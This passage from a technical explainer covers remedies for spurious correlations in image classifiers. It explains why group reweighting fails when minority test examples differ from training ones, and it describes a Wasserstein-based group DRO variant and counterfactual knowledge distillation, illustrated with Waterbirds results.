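All three remedies assume that a group's test examples resemble its training examples. This may fail for small groups even if nothing in the world has changed. Suppose that most of the 56 Waterbirds training images of waterbirds on land showed ducks, while most of the corresponding test images showed gulls. Larger weights would make the network better at recognising ducks on land, but might not help with gulls. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*,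 Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to reweighting in general, arguing that a few examples cannot cover the variety within a group, however heavily they are weighted. The problem worsens with several spurious attributes, because each one divides the groups further.

In their work on hierarchical ambiguity sets, Jo and colleagues enlarge group DRO's uncertainty set to cover such changes, as mentioned earlier. Each group's distribution can move from its training version P_g to a nearby distribution Q_g:

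$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_g q_g Q_g\;:\;W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

The distance W_∞ is the furthest that any part of the distribution has to move to turn P_g into Q_g. It is measured between the features in the network's last hidden layer, and labels are not allowed to change. W_∞ permits examples that the training set does not contain, whereas many other distance measures only permit new weights on the existing training examples.

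The constant ε sets how much change to allow. On Waterbirds, the limit for waterbirds on land is 7.9 times the limit for landbirds on land. The effect is easiest to see for a linear classifier on features z with the logistic loss and labels of 1 and −1. If the features can move freely by up to ε_g = ε/√n_g, the worst move is straight towards the decision boundary, and the loss on an example becomes

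$$\log\!\big(1+\exp(-y\,\theta\cdot z+\epsilon_g\|\theta\|)\big)$$

The classifier must therefore leave a wider margin around examples from small groups. The extra term depends on θ, unlike the group adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues, so it changes the gradient for every example.

To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed how standard benchmarks split minority examples between training and test data, in some cases without adding noise or outside images. They report that existing robust methods failed badly in these tests while theirs still performed well. However, the method covers only features close to those of some training example. If a gull's features are far from those of every duck in the training set, allowing for small changes to each duck's features will not cover the gull's.

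Another option is to create the missing examples. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method from Bender and colleagues, uses a diffusion model to alter each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher, either a person or another model, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. For example, a photograph of a blond woman might become one of a blond man, which adds to the rare group.

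In the nine settings of Delzer and Bender, this method had a mean worst-group accuracy of 63.4%, 15 points above group DRO. It needed no group labels, but the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, so the method could use information that group DRO did not have.
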